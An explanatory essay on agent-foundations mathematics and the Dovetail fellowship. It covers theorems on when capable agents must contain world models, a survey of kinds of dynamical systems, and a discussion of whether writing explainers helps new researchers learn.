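To estimate the probability p that a certain action leads to a certain state, you offer the agent a bet. It will try the action 20 times, and its first move commits it to one of two results: reaching the state at most k times, or more than k times. A competent agent bets on "more" when k is small and on "at most" when k is large. If p is 0.35, it should switch when k is around seven. The error in the resulting estimate is at most

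√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and p = ½, this bound is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. By contrast, they proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

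Santiago Cifuentes, a Dovetail fellow, removed two of the assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). The paper allows agents that act randomly, provided that δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for each bet would achieve at least half the best success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that do not act randomly, Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals than the original theorem, because each goal can have just two alternatives.

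The other extension covers agents that cannot see the full state, and it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states. The agent has to know the odds to place the right bet, but it can win without ever finding out that it has won. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing anything about it. The theorem therefore shows less about agents with poor senses than its title suggests.

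Assuming that an agent can pursue any of a vast range of goals is demanding. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a policy that is optimal for just one reward. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that choose one action for each state. If you initially treat all transition probabilities as equally likely, each policy is optimal in the same share of environments, because relabelling the actions turns an environment that suits one policy into one that suits another. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives you exactly n log m bits about the environment. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states.

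With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so you learn three bits about the environment. That is the most you could learn from any policy of this kind, since three bits are enough to specify any of the eight. A complete description of the environment would take 12 real numbers, and so infinitely many bits. The amount you learn is finite because mutual information is a difference between two entropies, and Altair had proposed using differences to handle infinite entropies.

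None of these results settles the agent structure problem, because a large enough look-up table could satisfy all the theorems without having agent structure. Altair's limit on description length is meant to exclude such tables, but none of the theorems uses it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need not use the recovered model for planning, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a model takes inside an agent. Wentworth had said in advance that he would give no credit for showing only that a system behaves as if it had a model. Another fellow, Winter Cross, approached structure more directly in "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", a talk listed for February 2026 in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*.

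Even a short program might not have separate parts for modelling and planning. One objection to Wentworth's version is that a program could sample a few possible models of the world, improve its plan slightly against them, throw them away and repeat. It could eventually reach the same plan as an agent with a world model without ever storing one. It would generally need more computation, so a theorem might still show that the most efficient programs separate modelling from planning.

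## What should a new researcher learn, and is writing explainers a good way to learn it?

The theorems about world models use several branches of mathematics. Richens and colleagues describe an environment by its transition probabilities, while Altair's proposed limit on look-up tables concerns the length of programs. A newcomer has to choose where to start, and Altair found this hard himself. In *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, he recalls feeling "overwhelmed and disoriented" by the many ways of describing "stuff happening over time".

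### A set of states and a rule

Altair's first guide to the subject was his December 2022 primer on dynamical systems. In such a system, a rule f sends every state in a set S to a state in S. Applying f t times, written fᵗ, gives the state t steps later. Every state has a next state, so a sequence of states never ends. It either reaches new states forever or returns to an earlier one and repeats from there. A system that has stopped is in a state that leads to itself. Two states may lead to the same next state, and some states may have no state leading to them.

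A state must include everything the rule needs. Five point-like particles bouncing around a box each have a position and a velocity in three dimensions, so their state takes 5 × (3 + 3) = 30 numbers. The 15 position numbers would not be enough, because particles in the same places can be heading in different directions.

The primer sorts systems into eight categories, according to whether time moves in steps or continuously and whether the states are finite in number, infinite but separate, continuous and bounded, or continuous and unbounded. Arnold's cat map, which shears and rearranges the pixels of a picture, moves in steps through finitely many states. In Altair's example, it restores the original picture after 150 steps. A pendulum hanging from another pendulum has continuous time and a continuous but bounded range of states.

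The scheme is easy to learn, but a system can change category without changing in any important way. Altair points out that a billiard ball rolls in a straight line between bounces, so you could describe the game with one time step per bounce. The primer also counts the states of a computer's infinite tape of 0s and 1s as infinite but separate, which is correct if all but finitely many squares are blank. If the tape can hold any pattern, it has as many states as there are real numbers. A system's category is therefore a poor guide to which theorems apply, which is a good reason for Altair's later view that the categories matter less.

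### Four kinds of system

The 2025 guide instead sorts systems by the branch of mathematics that studies them:

| Type | States | Rule of change | Key examples | Use for agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic process | The value of a random variable at each time | Draw the next value at random, with probabilities that may depend on earlier values | Repeated coin flips, Markov chains | Environments that an agent can't predict with certainty |
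| Measure-preserving dynamics | Points in a space where regions have a size, usually a probability | Apply a function that preserves those sizes | Irrational rotations, 2x mod 1 | Finding out when mixing makes optimization impossible |
| Topological dynamics | Points in a space with a notion of nearness | Apply a continuous function | Irrational rotations, Cantor space with the shift map | Observations and attractors |
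| Computability | An infinite tape and a machine's internal state | Follow a finite list of if-then instructions | Deterministic finite automata | AI systems, which run on computers |

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next value depend only on the current one. An irrational rotation turns a circle by a fraction of a full turn that can't be written as a ratio of whole numbers, so a point never returns exactly to where it started, however often the turn is repeated. Cantor space is the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and the shift map deletes the first symbol of a sequence. An attractor is a set of states that nearby states move towards, like the bottom of a valley. Altair doesn't say separately what stochastic processes are useful for, but the environments in the world-model theorems are Markov chains with actions added.

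Several of these examples are the same system in different forms. The map "2x mod 1" doubles a number between 0 and 1 and discards the whole part of the result. Starting from 0.8125, you get 0.625, then 0.25, 0.5 and 0. In binary, the same numbers are 0.1101, 0.101, 0.01, 0.1 and 0. Doubling moves every binary digit one place to the left, and discarding the whole part deletes the digit that crosses the point, which is what the shift map does.

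The doubling rule preserves size, meaning that the starting points that lead to any region have the same total width as that region. For example, a number that lands below ½ must start between 0 and ¼ or between ½ and ¾, and those two regions have a total width of ½. The rule also mixes, because each step removes one digit of what you knew about the starting number. Knowing the first ten binary digits narrows the starting number to a region of width 1/1,024, but after ten steps you know nothing about where the number is.

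Altair suggests that an optimizer can't work in a system that thoroughly mixes its states. Measure preservation alone implies a strong limit. Suppose the rule sends every state in a region A into a region B. Then A lies inside the set of all states that land in B. Because the rule preserves measure, this set is exactly as large as B, so B can't be smaller than A. If optimization means steering a system into a smaller region of its states, and we measure regions by the size that the rule preserves, then no measure-preserving system can optimize itself as a whole. One part of the system can still end up in a smaller region if the rest spreads out.

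If the starting number is chosen at random, with every number equally likely, its digits behave like independent flips of a fair coin. Someone who sees only the first digit at each step sees a stochastic process, although the rule is deterministic and only the starting point was random. Altair remarks that stochastic processes and measure-preserving systems are "essentially the same", and that people in both fields rarely mention this. A stochastic process converts to a measure-preserving system only if its statistics are the same at all times. A record of the actions of an agent that is still learning would not qualify, because the agent's behavior changes as it learns.

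In the topological version, two sequences are near each other if they agree on many initial digits. The shift is continuous because you need only the first eleven digits of a sequence to know the first ten digits of the result. Altair likes to describe topology as "the logic of finite observations". For example, if a sequence contains a 1, you can confirm this by reading far enough, but you can never confirm that every digit is 0. The doubling rule has no attracting point, because the first digit where two sequences disagree moves one place closer to the front at each step.

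Some numbers match two sequences. For example, 1000… and 0111… both stand for ½, just as 1.000… and 0.999… are the same decimal number. Probability theorists can ignore such cases because a random number has probability zero of being one of them, but the cases matter in topology because the two sequences differ in their first digit and are therefore far apart in Cantor space.

You can turn the doubling rule into a computation by writing the digits on a tape and moving the machine's reading head one square to the right at each step. The digits from the head onwards are the current number. If the starting number is random, the tape is full of coin flips, which is one of the ways Altair suggests giving a computer access to chance. A finite automaton has no tape to write on and only a fixed number of internal states, but two states are enough to track whether it has read an even or odd number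 of 1s. Computability also raises the question of how long a program must be to print the digits. A short program can print 0.010101…, which is one third, but for almost every number the program must grow by about one bit per digit, the same rate at which you lose knowledge of the starting point under the doubling rule.

### One formalism or several

Altair is content with several descriptions of one system. He treats theorems as tools for working out what follows if a situation fits a certain description, and he expects AI systems to fit different descriptions in different circumstances. He would accept a unified framework, but finding one is not a priority for him.

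A commenter under the post wanted a single framework, but admitted that this wish can be a sign of a crackpot as well as of someone about to discover a new paradigm. The commenter was interested in systems that funnel the world towards a few outcomes, and suspected that causality might matter more than time in such systems. For a beginner, Altair's approach seems better. The doubling rule shows that each branch makes a different fact easy to see, and a unified theory would still have to deal with awkward cases such as the two sequences for ½.

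Altair acknowledges that none of the four types is "open" in its standard form, so nothing outside the system can act on it. Someone who wants to study agents has to add actions to the rule. In an example from Cifuentes, the agent's next position depends on its present position and its action. There are five positions in a row and two actions, left and right. Each move has some chance of failing and leaving the agent where it is, and a move past either end returns it to the middle.

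We can open the doubling rule in the same way. Suppose that before each step an agent may flip the second digit or leave it alone. The step then makes that digit the first, so an agent that can see it can always keep the next number below ½. An agent that can't see it succeeds half the time if the starting number is random. The successful agent uses one new bit of information per step, the same amount that the doubling rule moves into first place.

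The other gap is category theory, which studies how mathematical structures relate and how they combine into larger ones. In November 2025 Altair reported giving up on several resources because he lacked the background. He also noticed that the projects in Safeguarded AI used a lot of category theory. Safeguarded AI is a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also funds Dovetail.

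### Learning by explaining

Altair writes explainers to find the gaps in his understanding, and he encourages new researchers to write them for the same reason. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he adds that people starting a project are reading unfamiliar papers and have to work out what they mean anyway. Once they know where the gaps are, they can decide whether to fill them. Writing explainers also gives them practice for when they have results of their own. Altair thinks readers benefit too, because most research is poorly explained. He thinks the ability to produce good results is unrelated to the ability to communicate them, and that academic incentives practically require papers to be harder to read than necessary.

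The Good Regulator theorem is an example of a result that needed explaining. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, written during the first fellowship, their paper makes misleading claims, uses non-standard notation and never states clearly what it proves. After explaining the theorem, the same fellowship went on to extend it, as Altair would hope. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge of its environment and tries to minimize the entropy of an output.

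In 2025, Dovetail offered as a fellowship project an explainer of Brudno's theorem, which relates the entropy of a dynamical system to the Kolmogorov complexity of its trajectories. A LessWrong reader could find Brudno's full paper only in Russian, and Altair replied that the group had also found only a shorter paper in English. The reader then had Claude translate the full paper and posted the translation after a casual check.

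Altair accepts that writing a good explainer takes time away from producing new results, but says that "so far it has seemed worth it to me". Later in the retrospective, when discussing why the fellows had published no papers, he wonders whether encouraging explainers was a mistake.

Explainers are also an imperfect test of understanding. Altair says mentoring taught him how independent writing skill is from research skill. He writes by putting his thoughts on paper as they come, and is puzzled that this doesn't work for other people. If the two skills are independent, a fellow who struggles to explain a theorem may understand it but write badly. A supervisor would need another test, such as asking the fellow to solve a new case.

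Writing an explainer may teach the writer just as much when others already exist, but readers gain less from it. Harwood, for example, introduces an explainer of Sam Eisenstat's paper on "condensation" by mentioning several good ones that came before it.

### The first fellowship

Altair received 14 applications for the first Dovetail fellowship, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow had already worked with him at AI Safety Camp. According to Dovetail's profiles, the four were two undergraduates, a master's student in applied mathematics and Harwood, the physicist. Altair turned down some applicants because their mathematics was too weak, and others because they were too advanced for him to help.

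The money came from a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing catastrophic risks. By mid-February 2025 Altair had spent about $24,000 of it on the fellows, who earned $25 an hour and worked roughly 1,000 hours in total, or about 240 hours each. He spent another $3,840 on a website, graphic design, copy-editing and recorded talks. He also looked into paying contractors to write two proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but decided it would cost too much.

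The fellows wrote four explainers, two posts with original results that Altair calls small, and two posts of informal opinion. One explainer, *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, thanks two other fellows and Altair for comments, so the fellows were reading each other's drafts. They produced no papers, and Altair says this is mainly because they had no results worth a paper yet. He thinks short projects that lead to papers usually involve experiments or have a leader with established research to build on, but he also blames his own lack of skill.

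Bringing the fellows up to speed took about three months, the full length of the original fellowship. Altair had seen the same thing at AI Safety Camp, and he extended the fellowship so they would have time for research. He also regretted giving the four fellows separate projects, because they collaborated less and he could not keep up with the technical details of each one.

Altair is frank about these problems, but his account can't show whether writing explainers helped. Nobody tested what the fellows understood before and after, and no comparison group spent the same hours on exercises or research. He does not say how many of the 1,000 hours went into explainers, so we don't know how much research time they took up. The fellows had also chosen to work with him and were already interested in the subject. Altair received almost entirely positive anonymous feedback, but he warns that people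 can attract funding and collaborators without making good use of them.

### The fellowships that followed

ARIA's money allowed Dovetail to expand. For the 2025 fellowship, Dovetail offered ten weeks of work, which could be extended to a full year, at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. For the next one, Dovetail (2026) raised the rate to £30 an hour, equivalent to £62,400 a year, and accepted only UK residents. Each time, it sought about four to six people besides the two leaders.

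Both calls are for applicants who are ready to do research at the level of graduate mathematics. Undergraduates can apply, but Dovetail expects them to have gone beyond what a science or engineering degree teaches. It looks for "mathematical maturity" and requires no specific knowledge past that point. Its main subjects are dynamical systems, probability, information theory, algorithmic information theory, measure theory and ergodic theory, most of which appear in Altair's toolkit. According to a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026), applicants need "strong mathematical research ability" but no experience in AI safety.

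Dovetail now estimates that newcomers need about six weeks to see how the field's ideas relate to its research problems, which would leave four weeks of a ten-week fellowship for research. If the earlier figure of three months is more accurate, the fellowship would end before fellows could start their research, though the two figures may describe different amounts of preparation. Dovetail treats the ten weeks as an extended trial and asks for some kind of write-up at the end.

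Cifuentes was much faster. He became a fellow in November 2025, and his paper on world models is dated 4 February 2026. He had a precise theorem to extend, and the 2025 call had already suggested adapting it, so he did not have to find a question first. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which came from outside the group, cites his paper and thanks him for comments on a draft.

Dovetail previously had no papers, but now has this one and the one by Harwood, Faustino and Altair. This doesn't show that the explainers helped, because the group's funding, fellows and projects also changed. Explainers are still part of Dovetail's work. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* includes an introduction to computational mechanics by Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate who was also writing an explainer on the subject. Cymbalista hoped to use what he learned to ask when one random process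 can be said to model another.

There is little direct evidence that any fellow learned from Altair's entropy posts. Dovetail lists them in *Our Writings* beside the fellows' own work, and its calls for applicants point to the group's LessWrong posts. But Altair's examples of what the first fellows read together are John Wentworth's posts on natural latents, a paper on factored space models and a textbook on singular learning theory. Fellows who worked on entropy had probably read Altair's introduction, but their use of entropy does not prove this, because the theorems they were extending already involve entropy.

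### Explaining the field itself

Altair has found agent foundations harder to explain than mathematics. He has found no single account of his research that suits both applicants and funders, so he wrote a wiki for Dovetail in which readers can follow links to the details they need. He says it is for people who already know about AI risk and is not meant to persuade anyone. The wiki includes Dovetail's list of results from other fields that somebody could extend to agents, which serves as a to-do list for newcomers. In early 2025 he thought the wiki should be about twice as long and have better explanations.

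A LessWrong reader who commented on another of Altair's posts was dissatisfied with nearly every attempt on the site to explain agent foundations, and blamed the subject rather than the writers. Altair had written that he could hardly imagine how experiments would be relevant to his work. The reader replied that without experiments, nobody can tell a useful mathematical model from an elegant one that describes nothing, and that humans and current AI systems can both be tested.

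Altair replied that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he intends to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have one, and he expected it might take a few more. Another commenter defended him by citing concepts that came largely from thought, such as Turing machines and information theory. The reader countered that the successful theories on that list had survived only because scientists later checked them against observations.

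The reader is right that better writing can't make up for a missing application. The entropy posts and the guide to dynamical systems explain mathematics that already works, so a student can check each step and try the methods on a new example. An explainer of agent foundations as a whole has to describe a theory that doesn't exist yet. The world-model theorems are easier to explain because they make definite claims about what can be recovered from an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues tried their method on trained agents.
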